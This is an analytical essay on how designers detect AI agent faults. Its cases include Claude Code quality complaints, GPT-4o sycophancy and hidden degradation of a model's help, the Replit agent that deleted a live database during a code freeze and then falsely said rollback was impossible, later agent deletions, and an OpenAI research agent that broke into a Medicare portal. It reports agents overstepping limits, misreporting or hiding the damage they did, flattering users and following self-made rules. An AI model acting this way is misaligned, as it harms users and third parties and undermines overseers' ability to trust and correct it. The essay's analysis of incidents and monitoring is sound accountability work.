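One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, tried to measure the decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that her analysis, published in early April, covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent used to read several files before an edit but had started editing almost at once. Her team also ran an automatic check for signs that the agent was giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission. The check found none until early March, then about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

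Her evidence was stronger on symptoms than on causes. According to her analysis, the depth of the model's reasoning fell by about 67% in late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that a February update had stopped Claude Code from displaying and storing the full reasoning text, so its absence from the saved sessions did not mean the model had reasoned less. He also said that since 9 February the model had determined how long to reason on each task, which could explain part of the difference. A commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested another explanation, that the team's own code had become so tangled that any agent would struggle with it.

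Other people in the thread used Claude Code heavily and had noticed nothing wrong. One cited an independent website that tracked the agent's performance and showed no problem. Several satisfied users said they divided their work into small, closely specified tasks, which may have suffered less from shallow reasoning.

Few customers could have repeated Laurenzo's analysis. According to a commenter who identified themselves as its author, Claude Code deleted session logs from the user's computer after 20 days by default, so anyone who had not changed the setting had "only memories to go off of". The designer had far better evidence than its customers but still took weeks to find the causes.

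### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic says it began investigating the reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes later affected different groups of users at different times, which made the overall decline look broad and inconsistent.

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A coding agent runs 100,000 sessions a day, and 0.5% of them draw a complaint even when nothing unusual is wrong. That makes about 500 complaints a day, give or take about 22 by chance (one standard deviation). An update then introduces a fault into 2% of sessions, raising the complaint rate in those sessions from 0.5% to 2%.

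| | All sessions | Affected sessions only |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Usual complaints | 500 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 22.3 | 3.15 |
| Complaints with the fault | 530 | 40 |
| Rise, in standard deviations | 1.3 | 9.5 |

The total would be 530 complaints instead of 500, which is unremarkable, but anyone who could pick out the 2,000 affected sessions would see complaints from them quadruple on the first day.

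More generally, let N be the number of sessions, f the share with the fault, c₀ the usual complaint rate and c₁ the rate in faulty sessions. The fault adds N × f × (c₁ − c₀) complaints to both the total and the affected group's count. Chance variation is about √(N × c₀) in the total but only √(N × f × c₀) in the affected group. Separating the group therefore makes the signal stronger relative to chance variation by a factor of 1/√f, which is about 7 when f is 2% and larger for rarer faults.

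Waiting several days would also reveal the fault, but only if nothing else changed the number of complaints. Over five days the fault adds 150 complaints, while the standard deviation of the five-day total is about 50. But a new release, a price rise or a widely shared angry post can easily add 30 complaints a day, and then waiting longer does not reveal the cause of the increase.

To separate the affected sessions from the rest, the designer needs a record of the conditions each session ran under, such as the software version, the settings and the server. The record must also include the condition that triggers the fault, which for the reasoning bug was an idle period of over an hour. With version numbers alone, the designer would have grouped together every user of the new version, including the many whose sessions were never idle that long.

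Searching many groups of sessions can cause false alarms. If a designer divides sessions into 1,000 groups by version, server and setting, and each healthy group sets off an alarm one day in a thousand, the designer will get about one false alarm a day. A jump from 10 complaints to 40 in one group would still stand out, but a jump from 10 to 20 might not.

The change in effort posed a different problem because it reached nearly everyone at once, leaving few unaffected sessions for comparison. Releasing a change to a small share of users first creates a comparison group. Anthropic now promises gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model's work worse, and broader tests of every change to the system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

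### Tracing complaints to versions and servers

Anthropic had much the same problem the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests to wrongly configured servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the software drop the most likely next word.

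The first bug, which sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, began on 5 August 2025 and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

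Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change. They had no clear way to link reports to recent changes. Their evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if the user had not submitted them as feedback. Relaxing these rules to find bugs faster would reduce users' privacy. When a customer submits a faulty session, engineers can examine it without reading everyone else's.

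In October 2025, after similar complaints about Codex, OpenAI redesigned the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The Codex team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It also moved all OpenAI employees to the version that customers used, which removed one reason why staff might not see a customer's problem.

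The team found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI took it out of service. A bug also made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In the invented service above, a fault in 0.25% of sessions that raised complaints by the same amount would add about four to the daily 500. That increase would be hard to detect in the total, but a user who submits an English answer that switches to Korean gives engineers a specific fault to trace.

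Reports of this kind are useful mainly for their detail. A hundred complaints that the agent "feels worse" may show that something is wrong, but an engineer can be led to the faulty code by one session reported with its version, settings and server.

### When customers like the fault

In all these cases customers disliked what was happening. With OpenAI's April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, by contrast, customers' approval helped to produce the fault and then to get it past review. GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

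OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

A thumbs-down often means something is wrong with an answer, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this new feedback signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

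OpenAI also considered users' approval when deciding whether to release the update. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old model. These users seemed to like the new model. The standard test results also looked good, but none of the tests used in release decisions measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed this impression against favourable figures and released the update. It later called the release "the wrong call" and said its testers had sensed something its measurements could not detect.

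OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Feedback also helped to end the episode, perhaps because people were now answering a different question. A rating after one reply records whether that reply seemed pleasant or useful then, while someone who has used the model for two days, or compared experiences with others, can notice that it praises everything. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

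GPT-4o in ChatGPT was mainly a chatbot, so a flattering answer could do no damage until a person acted on it, whereas an agent can act on a bad plan itself. The lesson from GPT-4o still applies to agents because users often judge an agent by its closing message and do not inspect each step. A coding agent that reports "all tests pass" may get a thumbs-up whether or not it ran the tests. If the designer then trains on those ratings, the training may reward convincing reports along with good work.

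Developers can also gauge approval by counting how many people keep using a product. The Codex team checked whether hourly user retention was linked to the hardware, version and server behind each request. It also tested performance separately on each type of hardware, a sensible precaution because people may keep using an agent that pleases them but does poor work.

The conflict is clearer with a refund agent. If it pays every claim without checking, customers will rate it highly and stop complaining, while the shop loses money.

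### Faults that customers do not see

Customers also cannot report a fault that they have no way of recognising. In June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with hidden limits on certain requests about developing advanced AI models. The model gave lower-quality help with these requests without refusing them or displaying a warning. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model card, its technical report on the model. AI researchers reacted angrily, and the company apologised, saying it had made the wrong tradeoff (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*).

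Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic before it dropped them on 10 June, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). A researcher who received a poor answer in those two days could not have told a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake. Without the disclosure, complaints would probably never have exposed the practice.

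The episode also made later complaints harder to interpret. In November 2026, users accused newer Claude models of sabotaging their work. The founder of a dating company wrote that Claude had silently added rules to his product that ignored users' stated preferences about skin tone. An Anthropic spokesperson, Edwin Arbus, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which the model follows rules it generated for itself during a long task. He also said Anthropic had deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training.

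A user with an unfinished task cannot easily tell which of these explanations applies. Arbus asked people to send the identifiers of affected sessions so that Anthropic could look for the cause. The company's own tests had already found a related problem in Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. According to iXBT, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty. Complaints cannot provide a rate like this because nobody knows how many users had the same problem and did not report it.

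Faults are even less visible when no person follows the work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ observed that people notice a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, but that in an automated pipeline the drop can remain "silent until 3 tasks downstream". By then the person who finds the damage may not know an agent was involved. Customers also have little reason to report harm that an agent does to third parties. To find such faults, a designer has to examine what its agents did, including in sessions nobody complained about.

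## The agent's own account: the Replit database deletion

Asking an agent what it did is the quickest way to find out, but its answer may be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent built by the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. When he asked it what it had done, it gave a full confession, which several news outlets quoted. Parts of the confession were probably accurate, but the agent also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

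### The deletion

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run and invest in software companies. He was trying out Replit's platform, where a user describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes the code, a practice known as vibe coding. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Replit was therefore the product builder and Anthropic the model developer.

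TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Lemkin began posting daily about the trial on 13 July. On 17 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the live application's records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes the exchange that followed. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" and the agent confirmed that it had. When he pressed for reasons, one reason it gave was that it had "panicked instead of thinking".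 At his request, it rated the severity of the damage at 95 out of 100.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces several of the posts. In one screenshot, the agent named the command it had run, `npm run db:push`. It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database because every version was gone. Lemkin tried the function, and it restored the database.

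Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July. He wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He added that Replit had backups and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. He also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist.

### What supports each claim

The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his full prompts or the whole sequence of events. The public evidence therefore consists mainly of his posts, his screenshots and Replit's replies. Replit confirmed on its blog, as carried by the aggregator PulseAugur, that its applications had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data.

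| Claim | Who made it | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in development deleted live data | Lemkin | Masad confirmed it |
| Development and the live application shared a database | Lemkin | Replit's blog confirmed it |
| Rollback restored the data | Lemkin | His post, and Masad's statement that backups existed |
| Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capitals | Lemkin | SaaStr's account |
| The agent ran `npm run db:push` | The agent | A screenshot of its reply |
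| The agent "panicked" when queries returned no data | The agent | Screenshots of its replies |

The best-known detail of the incident, the panic, has the weakest support.

### Why the confession is weak evidence

When Lemkin asked for reasons, the model generated its reply from a conversation that already included his accusation and probably his earlier warnings. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model produces a self-explanation in a separate computation, which starts from the answer it has already given. This computation is not guaranteed to use whatever drove the original decision, and it may produce a plausible story from the answer alone.

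Some parts of such a reply are more reliable than others. The command may still have been in the conversation, where the model could copy it. The agent could not reach the documentation on whether Replit could restore a database, so the model guessed. The only obvious source for the word "panicked" was the many human accounts of mistakes in the model's training data.

Lemkin's question was also leading. The agent answered "Yes" and repeated the charge almost word for word. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit fault makes further mistakes more likely, because its earlier messages influence its later ones. He infers from the posts that Lemkin routinely forced such admissions.

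An agent's account can be wrong even about its own commands. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case from the same month. A user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded. It tried to move the files one by one into the missing folder, which destroyed them, and then reported that stage of the work complete.

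Experiments on self-knowledge give mixed results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would behave, such as whether they would misuse a tool, and compared the answers with their behaviour. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a second model trained on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour.

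*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found, by contrast, that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even when the other models were stronger. If so, an agent's explanation may give investigators a useful lead, but an average improvement in prediction cannot establish why the Replit agent deleted the database.

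A contrite tone does not make an explanation more reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) studied six models' guesses about authors' ages and found that the model with the most self-critical explanations was also the most biased.

Agents often do not report the damage they do. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents in isolated test environments and checked for harm with ordinary code rather than a model's judgement. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

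*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) found fewer false reports among small open-weight models. These models caused damage in 739 trials and left no usable account in at least 149 of them, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. Of the 616 reports they wrote, at least 26 (4%) missed or denied the damage. The true share may be higher, because the researchers reread only the reports their software had flagged. The researchers advise operators to compare the database before and after the agent acts instead of trusting its report.

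### What independent records would settle

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which sets out a framework for reconstructing losses involving AI, applies the same principle to Replit. If an agent fabricates data or misstates whether rollback is possible, investigators have to rely on logs, database state, deployment history and backups.

Even the command the agent ran is uncertain. `npm run db:push` runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, typically one that changes the database's tables to match the code. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reconstructs the incident from public reports and gives the command as `DROP DATABASE`, which removes a whole database. A log of the agent's commands and the project's files as they stood that day would show what ran.

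A database can also log which account sent each instruction. That would help show whether the agent, Lemkin or the application itself deleted the records. But if all three used the same password, the log would list them as one user, and investigators would need Replit's session records to tell them apart.

The permissions matter because the freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and according to SaaStr, Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce it. A record of the account's permissions would show whether the agent was able to delete tables while its user was forbidding any change. A dated list of backups would have shown that the statement about recovery was false before Lemkin tried the rollback.

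These records would not show why the model chose the command. Wang and colleagues tested one possible cause, the shared database. In their reconstruction, a user reports a broken search function in a demonstration application. The project's automated tests begin by recreating the table of executives in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair deletes 1,206 live records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, no model deleted any live records.

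An agent can therefore destroy live data during ordinary work, with nothing resembling panic. The experiment does not show that Lemkin lost his data this way, because his agent named a different command.

### Who should answer

The case against Replit is strong. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the company as developer and deployer, and Lemkin and the deleted database's end users as harmed. Replit had designed a platform on which an agent doing development work could reach live data. Masad effectively accepted responsibility for that design when he said the deletion "should never be possible", because this implies that the platform should have blocked it whatever the model produced.

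Replit attributed the false statement about recovery to "hallucination", according to SFist. Masad's point about missing documentation is more useful because the company could fix that problem.

Lemkin was partly responsible too, because he let the agent keep its access to real records after complaining that it ignored instructions and invented data. In its own account, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and answers that the team never imagined the preview and live versions would share a database.

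The Stack was more critical of Lemkin. It considered "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project, and noted that Replit's quick-start guide covered rolling back changes, including database changes. On this view, Lemkin should have read the guide instead of believing the agent. He partly agreed, telling Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he knew now.

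This criticism is fair about the recovery, since Lemkin could have lost the data through misplaced trust if he had given up. But it doesn't apply to the deletion, which had already happened. Replit also advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget. A company that invites customers to build software by talking to an agent should expect them to ask the agent for help when something breaks.

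Anthropic supplied the models but did not control Replit's database permissions. It could still reasonably be held to account for how well its models follow explicit instructions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, differences between the reconstructed incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, and differences between models only 2%. The model mattered more in the eight reconstructed incidents where an agent had broken an explicit rule. In those eight, two OpenAI models caused no harm, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each caused harm in 23% of sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30%. These figures come from only about two dozen sessions per model, and all the models are newer than those behind the agent Lemkin used.

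### What Replit changed

Replit began separating development databases from live ones within days of the deletion, and the feature was in beta testing that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it.

This protection does not depend on the model following instructions. Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the user's message in reconstructions where agents had often caused harm. The agents still caused harm in 67 to 80% of sessions, compared with 85 to 98% without the reminder, so a twelfth warning in capitals might not have prevented the loss of Lemkin's data.

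The separation between the development and live databases has limits. When a user publishes an application, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one. These changes can include deleting a column that still contains data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, but a user who cannot code may not understand the warning. Some older applications also kept sharing a database with copies of themselves until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

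Masad also promised to improve restoration and to make the agent search Replit's documentation. Replit later launched Plan Mode, which lets users discuss ideas with the agent without changing the code. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Replit could make all these changes without knowing why the agent had run the command. An audit trail might have explained the deletion and helped to assign responsibility for it. It could not have prevented the deletion, and Lemkin still needed a backup to get his data back.

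### Later deletions and the dispute over Kiro

Kaya and colleagues describe two similar incidents from 2026. In February, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that deletes cloud infrastructure, using an outdated record of what infrastructure existed. The command destroyed the production database and its automated snapshots. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the hosting company, restored the data a day later from a snapshot it held internally.

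In April an agent working for the company PocketOS had a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. According to lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the deletion took nine seconds, and when someone asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions.

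Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three incidents, including Lemkin's, the instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a place the agent could not reach.

Companies do not always accept that the agent was at fault. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that another source called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

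Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, and denied the newspaper's report of a second outage.

The two accounts are compatible, since the role may have given the agent too much power and the agent may then have used it to delete the environment. Calling this user error blames whoever configured the role, who may be in a moral crumple zone. Amazon employed the user and also designed and deployed the agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company's leadership had set a target for 80% of developers to use the tool every week. Amazon's remedy, also organisational, was to require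 a second person to review access to production systems.

Outsiders have little evidence to check either account against. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the Kiro deletion, because public reports describe the harmful command but little of what came before it. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar, but never released it.

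## Harm to people who are not customers: the Medicare portal breach

Lemkin could see that his database was gone, and he could complain to the company that had built the agent. People who never used the agent may not be able to detect the harm or complain about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered, without permission, a website run by Services Australia, the government agency that administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agency had not asked the agent to do anything. It learned of the intrusion almost three months later, and only because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email.

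The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating for internal use only, without all the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI was therefore the agent's designer, deployer and user, so there was little doubt about which company should be held accountable for it. But nobody outside OpenAI knew that the agent had done anything wrong.

### What the agent did

OpenAI trains models to do research by giving them questions like those users might ask. The models are supposed to answer from published statistics. According to a company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure.

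Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it gained access that OpenAI had not authorised and retrieved both public and non-public files. Many news reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

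Researchers use this portal to look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail that it held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. He called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Most of the disruption came afterwards, when the government closed the portal, moved its data to a more secure system and began a forensic investigation.

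### Harm caused by a test

OpenAI was still training and evaluating the agent when it did the harm, although testing before release is supposed to protect the public from an agent's faults. Williams and colleagues avoided this danger in their Codex experiment by having a model imitate the agent's tools, whereas the research agent in June could reach live websites. Monitoring that begins at release would not have covered the research agent either, because it had not been released.

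Third parties can be in just as weak a position when the agent is a finished product. Suppose the refund agent cannot confirm that a kettle arrived broken, so it enters a courier company's private system and finds a photograph of the damaged box. The customer gets £40 and gives the agent a good rating. The shop sees a correct refund. The courier company has no way to rate the agent, and it won't know to complain unless it notices the intrusion itself.

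### Where the time went

On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, after a request from a senator. Information Age's chronology draws on these documents and, together with public statements by OpenAI and the government, gives a fairly precise account of the delay. In the table, a detection delay means that nobody had noticed the event, an interpretation delay means that people were working out what it meant, and a notification delay means that someone who needed the information had not received it.

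| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the previous event | Main kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | | |
| 12 August | OpenAI has an internal record of the incident by this date | 54 | Detection |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 29 | Interpretation and notification |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 1 | Notification |
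| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 4 | Interpretation |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 4 | Notification |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 5 | Interpretation |

OpenAI began looking for earlier incidents only after its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, came to light in July, and it might not have looked otherwise. If the search began on 20 July, when the link between that intrusion and OpenAI's agents emerged, then 31 of the first 54 days had passed before anyone was looking, and the search took up to 23 more days to find the Medicare incident.

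The next 29 days are harder to classify. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary because the agent had retrieved both public statistics and non-public files, and OpenAI had to work out which access was improper.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different reason at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The company therefore had no settled rule for when to tell an outside organisation what its agent had done, and further study of the agent's records could not have supplied one.

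News of the breach also travelled slowly within OpenAI. Marles met the chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and heard nothing about it. Kwon told the inquiry that Altman did not yet know of the breach, although others at the company did. The problem of many hands can therefore arise even when one company plays every role.

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at a public address for reporting security problems. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later. Gallagher later admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, since staff checked it only once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Contacting a known security official directly would probably have avoided most of this delay.

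The agency's staff began checking whether the warning was genuine after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and confirmed the weakness the next day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also received a report on 15 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

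Officials were still not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Meanwhile, government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the intrusion, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days later. The company was responsible for most of the 92-day delay. The government's nine days did little harm in this case, but they could have mattered a great deal if the agent had entered a system that held patients' records.

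### Searching billions of old runs

OpenAI searched past records in a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. The review found an intrusion that neither the company nor the Australian government had detected, as well as activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI could then describe the weakness to Services Australia, which confirmed it within days.

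The review was possible only because OpenAI had kept detailed records of runs that had seemed unimportant. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the record of 19 June would probably have disappeared before the search began.

People cannot read billions of runs, so software has to select the suspicious ones. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless run in a million, it produces about 1,000 false alarms for every billion runs, and somebody has to examine each one. A stricter filter produces fewer false alarms but misses more real intrusions. The number of intrusions a filter finds is only a minimum unless the designer measures how many known intrusions it misses. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI was extending its search to tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

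Even a thorough review of this kind comes too late to stop the event. It also came too late to warn Services Australia promptly of a weakness that other intruders might have found. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that the usual time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that measure, the 29-day gap between OpenAI's internal record and its email was itself a serious risk, even though nobody has reported a second intruder.

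OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models there work from stored copies of web pages. Like Replit's separation of databases, this protection does not rely on the model following instructions. As long as the block holds, an agent reading a stored copy of a government website cannot break into the real one.

The company also says its current monitoring would have detected the June activity and prompted an urgent staff review. Kwon told the inquiry that the company can now stop training if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI reports that it has since widened the coverage.

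### How OpenAI's account changed

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI also said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

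OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then the company was saying that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files", as quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

The two statements about credentials are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have found more evidence in the 18 days between them, or the email may have used "credentials" in a narrower sense. The difference matters because the agency needs to replace any password or key that an intruder has taken, and it would have had less reason to do so if it had relied on the first statement.

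Statements about the other three agencies changed too. On the day of the announcement, Marles said the agent's dealings with them appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. OpenAI later gave a less reassuring account, saying that the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales had returned operational logs and details of its application's configuration. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had retrieved survey statistics and reporting settings, and OpenAI said it was unclear how far these should have been accessible. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appeared to be public.

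OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to medical records has better support, because the government says the Medicare portal did not contain any. If that is right, the agent could not have taken medical records from the portal, even if OpenAI's search was incomplete.

Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". That is probably right, but early notices will sometimes be wrong. A designer can limit the harm by stating which records it has and has not examined, because "We have found no evidence" means little to a victim who doesn't know where the designer looked. It can also send the victim a correction as soon as a finding changes.

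### Hugging Face and access to the records

In the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI called "an unprecedented cyber incident", the victim already knew about the intrusion and could look for the culprit. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July 2026, and the link to OpenAI's agents emerged on 20 July. In the Medicare case, the company responsible had to discover the intrusion and then tell the victim about it.

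There was later a dispute over how much data the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had received. Such disputes are likely because the victim and the designer hold different evidence. A website's logs may show which requests arrived, when, and what the server returned. Unless the agent carries an identifier, the logs may not show that the visitor was an AI agent or which company ran it. The designer's records can show the task, the model's output and every tool call, but they may miss later effects on the victim's systems.

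Investigators therefore need both sets of records. If they receive only an extract chosen by the designer, they can check the events in it but cannot rule out others. Suppose the refund agent's builder gives the courier company the session in which the agent took the photograph. The courier company can compare that session with its own logs, but it cannot tell whether the agent did the same in 50 others. To find out, someone independent would have to search the builder's full records, or at least examine how the builder searched them.

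Full access to a designer's records could expose users' private conversations, trade secrets and descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses. An investigator bound by confidentiality could search the records without publishing them. According to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, Australia's parliamentary committee on AI favours a similar arrangement, in which independent evaluators have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems.

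In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence from the start, so the government was probably responsible for part of the 12-day wait for the technical briefing. The government also began its own forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. This investigation may be the best way to check OpenAI's account of what the agent read and wrote, as long as the portal's own logs from June still exist.

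### When to tell the victim

Six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended. The reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had recorded it internally five weeks earlier.

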